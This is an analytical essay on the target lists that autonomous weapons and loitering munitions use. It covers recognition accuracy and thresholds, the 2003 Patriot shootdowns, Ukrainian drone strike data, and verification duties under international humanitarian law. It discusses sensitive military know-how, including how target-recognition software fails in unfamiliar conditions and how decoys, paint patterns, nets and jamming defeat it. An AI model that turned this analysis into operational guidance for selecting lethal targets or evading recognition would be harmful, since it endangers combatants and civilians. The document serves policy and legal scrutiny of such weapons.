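An air-defence radar contributes to the fighting by transmitting. The Harpy detects those transmissions, so its measurement also partly tests whether the radar is doing what makes it a military objective. A wrecked radar or one in a museum does not transmit, so the Harpy has nothing to match. A tank in a museum keeps its outline, however, so a weapon that recognises tanks by shape could still match it.

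The emission is still a stand-in, though a closer one. It shows that a transmitter with a certain signal is working at that moment, but not who owns it or what stands beside it. The label "hostile" is an assumption made by the people who compiled the library. The method also has an obvious military drawback, because a radar crew can escape by switching off the radar.

Few other objects on a class list send out a signal that identifies their type. A tank can fight without sending one, so a weapon that targets tanks has to recognise them by their appearance in visible light, heat or radar echoes.

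### The threshold and the answer "none of these"

The confidence threshold usually applies to the result from the classifier, the part of the software that identifies an object's type. The meaning of a score depends on which labels the classifier can assign.

An ordinary classifier has to choose among the types it knows. It gives each type a raw score $z$ and converts the scores into shares that add up to one:

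$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier knows only tanks, self-propelled guns and missile launchers, and gives a combine harvester raw scores of 4, 1 and 1 for those types. The formula gives the tank a share of 91%. This means that the harvester looks much more like a tank than like a gun or a launcher, not that there is a 91% chance it is a tank. With a threshold of 90%, the weapon would still treat it as a tank.

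Raising the threshold reduces false matches but makes the weapon miss more real targets. A higher threshold protects unfamiliar objects only if they tend to get low scores. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives two reasons why they may not. There are too many kinds of unknown object for a model to generalise about them, and someone can alter an image so that it gets a high score.

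The alternative is open-set recognition, in which the software can also classify an object as none of the types it knows. In work involving the US Air Force Research Laboratory, Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025) describe one way to build it in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*. They train the networks on ten types of wanted target and three types of "confuser", their term for an object that is not a wanted target. They hold back further confusers to test whether the software also rejects objects it was not trained on.

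Their method uses a quantity called feature magnitude. Just before a network produces its output, it represents the image as a list of numbers, and the feature magnitude is the length of the vector those numbers form. Training pushes it above a set margin for wanted types and towards zero for confusers. The researchers average it over a group of separately trained networks. If the average is below a threshold, the software labels the image "none of these". Otherwise, it names the type with the highest score.

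Flynn and colleagues choose the threshold that maximises the share of confusers the software correctly rejects minus the share of wanted targets it wrongly rejects. This is a reasonable way to compare methods in a laboratory, but in a weapon it would give a one-point rise in missed tanks the same weight as a one-point rise in buses taken for tanks. A commander who cares more about avoiding the second error would want a stricter threshold and would have to accept missing more tanks.

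The method also shows that even a short target list requires training examples of many other types of object. Even if the commander has approved only two types, the software rejects harvesters and fire engines more reliably if it has been trained on examples of them. A type removed from the list should therefore stay in the training data.

A weapon that holds fire on every outlier can pass over many objects it has identified correctly. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes a test that flagged radar images as outliers if they lay far from a reference set. The test flagged less than 2% of the reference set but between 45% and 94% of 1,345 images in a related collection, depending on the network and the settings, even though the networks classified that collection very well on average.

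### Recognition in unfamiliar conditions

Much of the public evidence on how well machines recognise military vehicles comes from synthetic aperture radar. This radar builds an image from echoes collected by a moving aircraft or satellite, and it works at night and through cloud. For decades researchers have tested recognition software on MSTAR, an American collection of radar images from the 1990s that covers ten types of military vehicle. Modern neural networks correctly classify about 99% of its test images.

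Much of that score has little to do with the vehicles. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blacked out the middle of every MSTAR image, leaving only a thin frame of ground, and trained a network on what remained. The network identified the missing vehicle correctly 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Earlier researchers had traced this effect to ground clutter that the training and test images share.

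Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) designed a newer Chinese collection, *ATRNet-STAR*, to be harder. It contains radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. When training and test images came from similar conditions, the best of ten methods identified 96.4% of the vehicles correctly. Accuracy fell to between 12.9% and 33.6% when the researchers trained the methods on images from open ground and tested them on images taken among buildings, factories and trees. They attribute the fall partly to objects that hide a vehicle or add their own echoes to its image.

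Shaya repeated the test with another network and got 96.8% on familiar scenes and 22.8% on new ones. Showing the network only the vehicle raised the second figure to 30.8%, so the new backgrounds caused only a small part of the drop. A network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did no better, scoring 16.8% on the full images.

Accuracy also depends on the angle from which the radar looks down. Shaya kept the number of training images constant and varied the angle. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. An approval that lists a vehicle type therefore omits important information if it does not state the angles from which the software has learned to recognise it.

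Gaps in a library can also be hard to notice. In another of Shaya's experiments, 30 types had training images at the test angle, and ten had images only at an angle 45 degrees away. The network named the 30 well-covered types correctly 69% of the time, so somebody checking only those would have thought it fairly competent. It named the other ten correctly only 9% of the time, compared with 22% when none of the types had images at the test angle, and it assigned 89.5% of their images to one of the 30 well-covered types.

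Shaya concludes that a gap in the library leads the network to give a wrong name with high confidence instead of signalling uncertainty. The experiment supports only part of this, because the network had to choose one of 40 names and had no "none of these" option. It is still unknown whether a rejection test would have caught the errors. Shaya's remedy does not require a better network. The radar's angle is always known, so the system can compare it with the angles in the library and pass doubtful cases to an analyst. An autonomous weapon that is out of contact could not do this and would have to hold fire.

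These results show that a high score in familiar conditions is poor evidence of performance elsewhere. The percentages do not estimate how often a weapon would mistake a car for a tank. Naming 40 civilian models is difficult, and confusing two makes of car would not matter to a weapon looking for tanks. Armed forces may also have better data than the public collections, since Boulanin and Verbruggen note that such data are often classified.

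Recognition accuracy varies similarly with ordinary cameras. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, tested a general image model on 289 pictures of military vehicles cut from three videos filmed in Ukraine. The model had to assign each vehicle to a functional class, such as armoured personnel carrier or military truck. Its accuracy was 81% in one video, 88% in another and 45% in the third, and the researchers attributed the difference to video quality. They had not trained the model for the task or tried to build the best classifier, so specialised software might do better. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) reports that vehicle detectors also lose accuracy when the place, lighting or camera angle changes, and that retraining with limited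 information about the new place recovers some of the lost accuracy.

None of these studies reports how often a system mistakes a civilian vehicle for a listed military one, which is the figure a commander most needs. Liu and colleagues combined their civilian vehicles with the MSTAR ones, and the best method named 85.2% of the images correctly. But in that overall score, mistaking a bus for a tank counts the same as mistaking one car for another. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tests software on military images but puts tanks, military trucks, cars and buses into a single "vehicle" class. That is enough for a system that alerts a human operator, but it can't be used to enforce a class list.

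### An invented example: adding trucks to the list

Suppose an area contains 10 enemy armoured vehicles, 30 enemy military trucks and 2,000 civilian vehicles. The software correctly matches 90% of vehicles of a listed type. It mistakes 0.05% of civilian vehicles for armoured vehicles and 2% for military trucks. The second rate is higher because civilians drive similar trucks. These figures are invented.

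| Types on the list | True matches | False matches | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armour and trucks | 9 + 27 = 36 | 1 + 40 = 41 | 47% |
| Armour only | 9 | 1 | 90% |

Leaving trucks off the list means forgoing 27 military trucks and sparing 40 civilian vehicles. If the weapon has one warhead and is equally likely to meet any of the matching vehicles first, its chance of hitting a civilian vehicle is 53% with trucks on the list and 10% without them.

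With 67 civilian vehicles for every military truck, a 2% error rate produces more false matches than there are trucks. For 90% of the truck entry's matches to be correct, the software could make no more than three false matches among the 2,000 civilian vehicles, an error rate of 0.15%. On a road with the same trucks but only 100 civilian vehicles, the original software would make two false matches and 27 true ones, so 93% of its truck matches would be correct. Whether the entry is acceptable or reckless to use can therefore depend on the amount of civilian traffic.

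Setting a stricter threshold for trucks is an alternative to removing them from the list. If it cut the false-match rate for trucks to 0.2% and the detection rate to 50%, the weapon would find 15 trucks and make four false matches, so 79% of its matches would be correct. The commander would have to judge whether that is good enough.

Listing only armour does not make the weapon safe either. One false match is an average for the whole area, and if the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance of at least one. They may well not be independent, because a model of tractor that fits the tank profile once will probably fit it again. The rates also depend on which vehicles are on the road, so if people flee the area in lorries, the false-match rate for trucks will rise even if the software is unchanged.

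### Correct matches with the wrong object

Better software can reduce all the errors in the example. It helps less with decoys built to fit the profile, or with objects of the listed type that do not belong to the enemy.

Decoys work because a profile consists of measurable stand-ins for the target. An inflatable tank has the right outline, a heater inside can imitate the engine, and metal foil can return a radar echo. A cheap transmitter can imitate a radar's signal. Combining several sensors makes a convincing decoy more expensive, but the enemy still only has to imitate what the weapon measures. *CCDNet* (2026) trains an infrared detector to tell small targets from distractors with similar features, and the detector produces fewer false alarms than earlier methods. This helps against distractors like those in its tests, but an enemy who learns what the detector relies on can build a different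 decoy.

The weapon will not distinguish a rubber decoy tank from a real one. The attacker loses a munition when it hits a decoy, and the strike endangers civilians if the decoy is near their homes, as in a village.

Kayser and Pletsch expect opponents to alter the appearance of objects to mislead the software. In one experiment, a pattern on the shell of a 3D-printed turtle made an image classifier identify it as a gun. In a military test, marines avoided detection by hiding in boxes or doing somersaults. Hiding a real target harms the attacker, and it can also endanger civilians if the attacker responds by loosening the profile. For example, disguising a tank as a lorry puts pressure on the attacker to accept lorries as matches.

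A captured T-72 keeps the same hull and engine, so software that identifies it as a T-72 with a score of 99% is right, even though the tank has changed sides. The same problem arises when both armies use the same model. No confidence threshold can solve it, because the score measures how well the object fits the type, not which side it belongs to.

People have to supply that information in another way. They can confine the search to ground where none of their own forces are operating, if they know where those forces are. They can use painted markings, but mud can cover these and the enemy can copy them. Aircraft carry identification friend or foe transponders, which answer a coded radio challenge. A correct answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may be broken or the aircraft may belong to a neutral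 state or an airline.

Two radars of the same model can transmit slightly different pulses because of small differences in their components. Software might one day use these differences to tell enemy radars from friendly ones of the same model. *BladeSEI* (White, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a dataset from University College London, the Alan Turing Institute and the British defence laboratory Dstl, contains recordings of 12 software-defined radios sending radar pulses. The team repeated the recordings on a second day and again after changing the radios' temperature, so that researchers can test whether the differences persist.

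The receiver is a weak point in this approach. According to *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026), rules for rejecting unknown transmitters may become unreliable when moved to a new receiver. Every loitering munition carries its own receiver. An attacker would also need earlier recordings of individual radars. A list built from these recordings would identify particular radars but not their locations, so it would fall between a class list and a named-target list.

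### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Mistakes about allegiance and type can occur together, as they did during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American Patriot batteries were defending coalition forces against incoming missiles, which are among the least controversial targets. On 23 March a battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April the Patriot system misclassified an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the pilot died when the aircraft was shot down.

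In 2004 the British Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Its criteria were based on the many such missiles available worldwide, and the descending Tornado's flight path met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the threat known to exist in Iraq. Although "anti-radiation missile" was a narrow entry, the profile used to recognise it was broad enough to fit an aircraft coming in to land.

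The Tornado also did not answer the battery's friend-or-foe challenge, and the board thought the most likely reason was a power failure. The battery lacked its full communications equipment, and its crew had about a minute to decide. The crew made the decision to fire, but they relied on the label the software had given the aircraft.

In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. It noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in a region with some 60 Patriot batteries. The batteries therefore had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely error could be expected. Iraq fired few ballistic missiles by comparison. The same arithmetic applied to civilian lorries in the example of the trucks. The task force also criticised the system's largely automatic operation, in which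 crews had learned to trust the software. It recommended closer human oversight, better identification equipment and better links between batteries and the rest of the air-defence network.

The United States and its NATO allies have since replaced the friend-or-foe mode that performed badly in 2003 with a newer encrypted one. The US Army has also begun to field a command network that lets a Patriot battery use information from other radars, so its crew depends less on its own screen. These changes make it more likely that somebody will notice a wrong label, but a flight path can still fit both an aircraft and a missile. Minor and colleagues note that missile-defence systems have hit civilian aircraft for the same reason. In December 2024 the American cruiser *Gettysburg*, which uses a different air-defence system from Patriot, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea after its crew took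 the aircraft for an incoming missile. Both aviators ejected and survived.

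## What a commander gives up with a narrow list

A list confined to objects that are military by nature leaves out many targets that a commander may lawfully attack. The commander can still attack them if people study them and approve them by name, or if an operator approves the strike when a drone finds one. The commander gives up only the option of sending a weapon to find and strike such targets without anyone checking them first.

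### Targets that depend on context

Somebody has to judge who has a requisitioned lorry today and what it is carrying. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, notes that Russia and Ukraine, both short of equipment, have used civilian vehicles for supply, medical evacuation and fast assaults. A van may be carrying shells while an identical one on the same road carries wounded soldiers. Forces that regularly use such vehicles have a duty to mark them, but Wood accepts that even marked ones are harder for people and machines to identify.

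A pickup with a machine gun bolted to its bed is a closer case, because the gun is military by nature and the pickup arguably becomes part of a weapon. A person would still have to check that the object in the bed is a gun and not a drill or a bundle of pipes. The people around it might be police, or villagers guarding their homes. Wood observes that in civil wars, fighters and civilians may look the same and carry the same arms.

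For a command post in an ordinary building, somebody has to judge whether the staff are still there and who shares the building with them. For a bridge, they have to judge whether the enemy will need it, whether another crossing would serve as well, and who will be on it when the weapon arrives.

People are the hardest case. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian stealing weapons from a military base. A thief who means to sell them is still protected, but one taking them to the other side is participating directly in the fighting and may be attacked while doing so. A camera would record the same movements in both cases. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may also look, to a sensor, much like one about to raise it to fire.

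Staff can put bridges and buildings on a named-target list, so the targets a commander gives up with a narrow class list are mainly vehicles and people, which move.

### What Ukrainian drones hit

Ukraine's drone units film their strikes and report them centrally, so there is an unusually large public record of what an army attacks. They logged 819,737 confirmed hits in 2025, according to the defence minister's figures in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone Army Hit 820,000 Russian Targets in 2025* (2026). These included 240,000 hits on soldiers, 62,000 on light vehicles, 29,000 on heavy military equipment and 32,000 on drones.

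The Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of the Ukrainian military, publish their own counts. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drone forces claim 168,000 targets hit, $20 billion in damage* (2026) covers their first seven months, from June 2025. Interfax-Ukraine's *Unmanned Systems Forces strike 913 enemy targets in past 24 hours* (2026) gives a daily tally of 913 targets. The three counts compare as follows, in rounded shares of each total.

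| Count | Soldiers | Tanks, guns and other heavy equipment | Lighter vehicles and motorcycles | Drones | Other or not itemised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All drone units, 2025 | 29% | 4% | 8% | 4% | 56% |
| Unmanned Systems Forces, first seven months | 30% | 2% | 8% | no figure | 60% |
| Unmanned Systems Forces, one day in February 2026 | 29% | 2% | 5% | 12% | 52% |

Heavy equipment and drones are the categories most likely to be military by nature. In 2025 they made up 17% of the hits with a published type, while soldiers made up 66%. The by-nature share could be higher, because nobody has clearly defined the light vehicle category. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026) describes it as including cars and ammunition stores, while Resilience Media (2026) quotes the minister as writing "light armored vehicles". If all the light vehicles were armoured, the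 by-nature share would double to 34%.

The gap in the last column is a bigger problem. More than half of the 2025 hits have no published type, so the by-nature share of all hits could in principle be anything from 7% to 71%. The figures also come from one side in the war, and outsiders cannot check them. They partly reflect incentives, because units earn points for verified strikes. Army Technology reports that hitting a Russian combat drone appears to earn more points than hitting a tank.

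Armour appears to have become a rarer target. Ukraine's General Staff separately estimates Russian losses to all weapons. Its update in RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's losses in Ukraine as of December 26* (2025) added three tanks, three other armoured vehicles and 74 artillery systems in a day. The cumulative totals average about 25 tanks and other armoured vehicles a day since the invasion began. One day proves little, but the Unmanned Systems Forces also claimed ten times as many motorcycles as tanks in their first seven months.

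The number of strikes rose sharply in 2026, to just over a million by mid-July. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (2026) that these strikes killed or seriously wounded about 193,500 Russian soldiers, which is roughly 19 for every hundred strikes. The ministry lists air defences, vehicles, command posts and drones among the other targets but gives no numbers for them, so it is unclear which kinds of target account for the growth.

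Counting hits also treats all targets as equally valuable, though destroying an air defence system can expose everything it was protecting. Only 35 of the 53,755 targets that the Unmanned Systems Forces claimed to have hit in July 2026 were air defences, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drone force hit 53,755 Russian targets in July* (2026).

Most importantly, human operators chose nearly all of these targets. A commander loses the chance to attack an unlisted target only if no person can decide in time whether to attack it. Suppose 80% of the targets a force meets are off the list and the link to an operator fails in 10% of encounters. If the link fails equally often for listed and unlisted targets, the force loses the chance to attack 8% of the targets it meets. If its drones have no link at all, it loses the chance to attack 80%.

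### What drones with onboard recognition attack

The best-documented use of such drones is against lorries. In 2026 an officer of the Azov corps of Ukraine's National Guard described the method in an interview for TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*. Each unit gets a section of road and sends drones there in "hunting mode". Intelligence staff say which types of vehicle and cargo have priority. The software can recognise a type of target and strike it without an operator, which lets a unit launch several drones at once. Azov's policy is still to have an operator make the decision, because the corps does not want to rely too much on the software.

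The vehicles hit by Hornet drones include Kamaz and Ural lorries, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Deploys Ex-Google CEO-Backed AI Hornet Drones Against Russian Logistics*. Trench Art's *Ukraine's New Secret Weapon Is Blasting Russian Truck Convoys* (2026) reports that Russian forces near Pokrovsk also bring up supplies in Buhanka vans, a model that civilians drive too.

The wider campaign shows how quickly a narrow list can fall behind what a commander wants to hit. ACLED's *Ukraine’s drone campaign is dismantling Russia’s military supply network* (2026) records 361 Ukrainian attacks in the first half of 2026 along the road from Rostov to Crimea. ACLED, which collects data on armed conflicts, divides them into three phases:

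- In January and February, Ukraine mostly hit radars, air-defence systems and depots.
- In March and April it turned to traffic. Attacks on lorries, fuel tankers and convoys rose from 11 in March to 30 in April.
- In June, after Russia had closed the main road to military vehicles and begun using other routes, Ukraine struck bridges, railways and energy infrastructure.

A by-nature list would have covered the radars and air-defence systems, whose destruction opened the airspace for the later strikes. It would have covered few of the vehicles with any confidence and none of the bridges.

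Investigators believe that a Russian drone chose its own target when it killed three civilians at a filling station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation. The attack was one of a series in which the drones had cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas. An operator is thought to set a destination, such as a filling station, where the drone then picks out an object it has learned to recognise, such as a propane tank. This account comes from Ukrainian experts and officials. The reporters photographed the computers in two other wrecked drones, but the article does not show the wreck of the one that killed the civilians.

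Another Russian model, the V2U, also has no equipment for operator control and selects its own targets, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. Ukraine is testing systems that choose their own targets in Crimea, and Meduza knew of no deaths from those tests. In an earlier trial near Bakhmut, ten quadcopters were given an area but no target list. They flew to the front with instructions to destroy everything they met, and they killed two Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) takes this account from New Scientist, which confirmed it with the manufacturer.

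These cases show that developers are trying to target wider categories, but there are too few cases to tell how common such attacks are. According to Meduza, armies had until then used machine vision on a large scale only for the last stage of an attack, after an operator had picked the target.

### Wrongful strikes, foresight and testing

The main argument for a narrow list is that the weapon will hit fewer civilian objects by mistake. In the invented example of the road with 2,000 civilian vehicles, leaving trucks off the list spared 40 of them, but it also spared 27 military trucks. Critics can reply that this counts only one weapon's mistakes, not those of the whole operation, and that the civilian drivers may be worse off if the commander shells the road instead. This objection is strong whenever the commander would attack the trucks anyway and has no means more precise than shelling.

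The list also does not prevent deliberate attacks on objects it would exclude. A by-nature list would exclude propane tanks at a filling station, but if the people who launched the Zaporizhzhia drones wanted to hit filling stations, they would not have used such a list.

A second argument for a narrow list is that a commander has to know beforehand what else could trigger the weapon. If the list contains two types of radar, the commander can find out what else transmits a similar signal, but each further entry has its own lookalikes to check.

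Wood replies that a weapon can make mistakes and still be predictable. Some anti-tank munitions respond to sound or ground vibration and may attack heavy construction or farm machinery. A commander who knows this can estimate the danger. Wood thinks the attack may still be lawful if destroying the armour is vital, no available weapon is more selective, and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. This is a good answer for purpose-built military trucks, because engineers can measure how closely they resemble civilian models. It is weaker for requisitioned vans, because the share of vans in enemy service can change from one day to the next.

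Testing raises the same difficulty. Engineers can measure how often software recognises tanks by checking its answers against labelled pictures. This method doesn't work for deciding whether a van is a lawful target, because the same van may carry military supplies one day and bread the next. Engineers therefore can't use any collection of images to measure how often the weapon would be right. Supporters of a wider list could answer that intelligence staff might estimate what share of vans on a certain road are military. That is possible, but the approval would then depend on the estimate and lapse when the estimate went out of date.

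Even a short list and good test results may not be enough for a military to adopt a weapon. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States developed LOCAAS, a small loitering weapon meant to find mobile missile launchers. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) recounts that it could fly about 70 miles, search 62 square miles and attack only what matched its library of approved targets. LOCAAS passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially over larger areas and longer searches.

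### Disguise, jamming and heavier weapons

An enemy who learns that certain weapons attack only armour can move soldiers and shells in vans. Both sides in Ukraine do this, which shows that armies can operate this way but not that a narrow list causes the change. Wood attributes it to shortages, and the drone operators attack vans and motorcycles as well as tanks, so switching vehicles gives no immunity.

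The better reply is that disguise makes it harder for the enemy to move fuel. The Azov officer says that a car reaching the front brings perhaps 40 litres in two canisters, while a tanker further back carries several tonnes. An army that gives up tankers needs far more drivers and journeys, and human operators can still attack its cars. Adding vans to the list would put every van owner in the area at risk, and the enemy could change vehicles again.

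The enemy can also adapt after an entry is added. Since the strikes on lorries began, pictures have appeared of Ural and Kamaz lorries painted with white stripes or swirls, apparently to confuse the recognition software. Russian forces have also hung nets and posted people with shotguns every 50 metres along important roads. The officer claimed that none of this was working yet but thought that it might in about a month.

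Jamming is a more serious objection, because a person can decide only while the link works. The officer estimates that electronic warfare makes up about a tenth of the effort against drones, and that nets, interceptors and gunfire make up much of the rest. That is one unit's impression, and the officer warns that the enemy may jam today's frequencies within a month.

A commander can get round much of the jamming by having the operator pick the truck while the link is good and letting the software follow it for the last part of the flight. Azov's American-made Hornet drones can lock on from 300 to 500 metres away, which defeats most jammers carried on vehicles, according to Militarnyi's *American Hornet*. But the lock can fail. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked on to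 an armoured vehicle and then swerved into a pile of debris. The method is also useless where the enemy can cut the link over a whole district, long before the drone sees anything. There, the commander has to give up unlisted targets or find another weapon for them.

That other weapon may be worse for civilians. Wood imagines an enemy headquarters in a city, with five to ten civilians working inside and an office block next door. The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which would kill everybody in the building, or send in an armed quadcopter that recognises uniforms and weapons. The quadcopter would probably shoot three to five civilians because it mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. If the headquarters is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths, both attacks are proportionate, but the quadcopter kills fewer civilians. Wood concludes that the law sometimes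 requires using an autonomous weapon.

Whether that follows depends on what counts as an attack. Wood treats the whole mission as one attack on the headquarters, carried out by the person who launched the drone. On this view, a secretary shot by the drone is in the same legal position as one killed by the bomb blast. If each engagement is a separate attack, as the ICRC holds, the commander would be launching several attacks on people and expecting three to five of them to hit civilians.

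The commander may have more than two options. A drone whose operator approves each shot might spare the secretaries, or a bomb could be dropped at night, when the office block might be empty. If thick walls block the drone's signal and the attack cannot wait, Wood's comparison is hard to dismiss. Even then, it supports an exception for one building that people have approved by name, but not adding "people" or "command posts" to the list of a weapon that searches a whole district.

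Ukrainian drones have also dropped mines to block highways in the occupied south, and the mines led to travel restrictions on part of the coast road to Crimea in May 2026, according to a commentary from RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore. A drone that attacks only Ural and Kamaz trucks is more selective than a mine that any heavy vehicle can set off, so a rule that kept trucks off the drone's list but still allowed the mines could increase the danger to civilian drivers. On that road, however, operators were already choosing trucks by video link, which is more selective than either the drone's list or the mines.

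CNAS makes a broader claim, that better recognition software will reduce civilian casualties. It cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which mistaken identity caused about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by US forces, and people made most of those mistakes. It also cites the American cruiser *Vincennes*, whose overloaded commanders shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Software might have helped there, because the commanders had to distinguish between two types of aircraft, an airliner and a fighter. It would help less where the doubt is about a person's role or intentions, as it often is in a counter-insurgency. Software can also prevent a mistake like the one on the *Vincennes* without any authority to choose targets or fire, by warning the crew that an aircraft may be an airliner.

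### Handling an object that is not on the list

A weapon will meet many objects that its list does not cover, and designers have to settle in advance what it does about them.

| Rule | Time | Communications | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the object | None | None | None during the flight |
| Report it and wait for a decision | Seconds or minutes per object | A link good enough for pictures | An operator with authority to decide |
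| Attack it only in an area without civilians | Hours or days of preparation | None at the moment of the strike, but a link is needed to call off the search | Analysts to check the area and keep watching it |

Ignoring unlisted objects is the cheapest option and works under jamming. But the commander gives up any targets that aren't on the list, and loses the munition if it runs out of fuel before finding one that is. ACLED reports that the Ukrainian drones cost less than $50,000 each, compared with about $2 million for a Storm Shadow cruise missile, so a wasted flight matters less than it used to.

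Reporting to an operator recovers some of the lost targets, but a van at 60 kilometres an hour travels a kilometre for every minute the operator takes. The drone has to follow it, using fuel and perhaps losing sight of it. The reports also have to be selective. If one operator spent a minute on each of the 67 truck matches in the invented example, finding the 27 military trucks would take over an hour. Several drones reporting at once would need more operators, or would push one operator towards approving matches without studying them. CNAS notes that a data link could have eased the Pentagon's worries about LOCAAS, but would have added cost and created new weaknesses for an enemy to exploit.

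The arrangement also needs a rule for what the weapon does when nobody answers its report. If it holds fire, the commander loses a target whenever communications are jammed. If it attacks after a delay, jamming has the same effect as adding every reportable object to the list, so the list is no longer narrow.

The third rule suits places that civilians cannot easily enter. The American CAPTOR mine, fielded in 1979, was anchored in deep water and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. CNAS judges that the risk of a mistake was extremely low, because there was nothing civilian at that depth and friendly submarines knew where the mines were. CAPTOR's target list was also narrow, since it excluded surface ships. The ICRC wants limits on both targets and area, and would not let a commander widen the list because the area is empty of civilians.

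On land, somebody has to establish that an area is empty of civilians and then keep checking. About 95% of the targets that the Unmanned Systems Forces claimed in July 2026 were near the front, at an average of 3.7 kilometres from the line of contact. If civilians have left that strip, a wider list of vehicles there might do them little harm, but being close to the front does not prove that a village is empty. A wider list is riskier on roads further back. When Russia closed the coast road to military traffic in May, a lorry still on it was more likely to be civilian than before. Permission to attack all lorries there would have become more dangerous to civilians, while the military reason for it weakened.

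The absence of civilians from an area also does not protect soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, so it can justify adding vans to a list more easily than adding people.

### When the trade is worth making

A commander gives up least with a narrow list when the enemy depends on things that are military by nature and the commander wants to destroy those first. This is true of strikes on air defences at the start of a campaign and of most attacks on warships and submarines. The commander also gives up little when operators can usually communicate with their drones, because they can then deal with vans and pickups as they appear. If civilians share the roads with the enemy, the case for a narrow list is strong even when it excludes many targets, because each wider entry would put many people at risk.

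A by-nature list is harder to justify when the enemy moves mainly in ordinary vehicles, jamming covers the whole area, and the only other way to stop the traffic is with mines or shellfire. If staff can also show that civilians have left, a time-limited permission to attack vehicles there may cause less harm than mines or shellfire would. When the enemy fights mostly on foot, a narrow list leaves an unsupervised weapon with little to attack, and a commander would do better to spend the money on more operators and more reliable links.

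## Who approves the list and what approval settles in law

A commander who approves a class list makes a legal decision about objects that nobody has found yet. The decision has to satisfy Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, which requires those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to "do everything feasible to ..." that they are attacking a military objective, that it has no special protection, and that nothing else in the Protocol forbids the attack. Sari notes that this duty to verify is also customary law.

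The duty to identify targets as military is a duty of effort, so an attacker can fulfil it and still hit the wrong object. An early draft would have required attackers to "ensure" that they had identified their targets as military, but the British delegation thought this absolute obligation unrealistic. The negotiators instead agreed to require whatever is practically possible in the circumstances, given humanitarian and military considerations.

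States differ on how sure an attacker must be that an object is a lawful target. According to Sari's survey of military manuals, Britain gives an object the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial", and Norway requires that the object is more likely than not a lawful target. France and Spain require reasonable certainty. The United States requires a good-faith belief that rests on more than speculation. Sari thinks the required certainty should vary with the military advantage and the danger of a mistake.

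These standards can be compared roughly with the share of matches in a given area that are correct, but not with a confidence threshold. In the invented example of the truck entry, the same threshold produced a share of 93% on the quiet road and 40% on the busy one, which is too low even for Norway's standard. A commander who approves a threshold without an estimate of civilian traffic therefore cannot tell whether a match will meet any of the standards.

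At the treaty negotiations, Switzerland and Austria argued that only senior commanders could realistically carry out these precautions. Most states now take a wider view. Under the British manual, responsibility extends to anyone with discretion over how to carry out the attack, from commanders-in-chief to a single soldier who opens fire on their own initiative. By that test, the officer who draws the search area for an autonomous weapon shares the duty, and the operator who chooses when to launch it may share it too.

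### The four parts of verification

Sari divides verification into gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and confirming that the object about to be struck is the one that was assessed. People can do all four for a named target, but with a class list they can complete only some of the work before launch.

| Part of the duty | Work people can do before launch | Work left for the flight |
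|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Find out what else in the area resembles the listed type | Detect and measure the object |
| Judging reliability | Test the sensor and profile, and set the threshold | Compare the object's score with the threshold |
| Legal characterisation | Decide that the listed type is a military objective | None, if every object of that type in the area has the same status |
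| Confirming the particular object | None | Establish that this object belongs to the type |

In Sari's analysis, people complete the legal characterisation in advance. They can decide that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives by nature, but that decision does not establish whether a particular object on a road is a launcher or a lorry.

Listing a type of object only partly settles whether a particular one may lawfully be attacked, because a museum tank or a launcher beside a dam can belong to a listed type and still be off limits. Approval of a class therefore permits a strike only if the object is of the listed type and the commander's assumptions about the area are correct.

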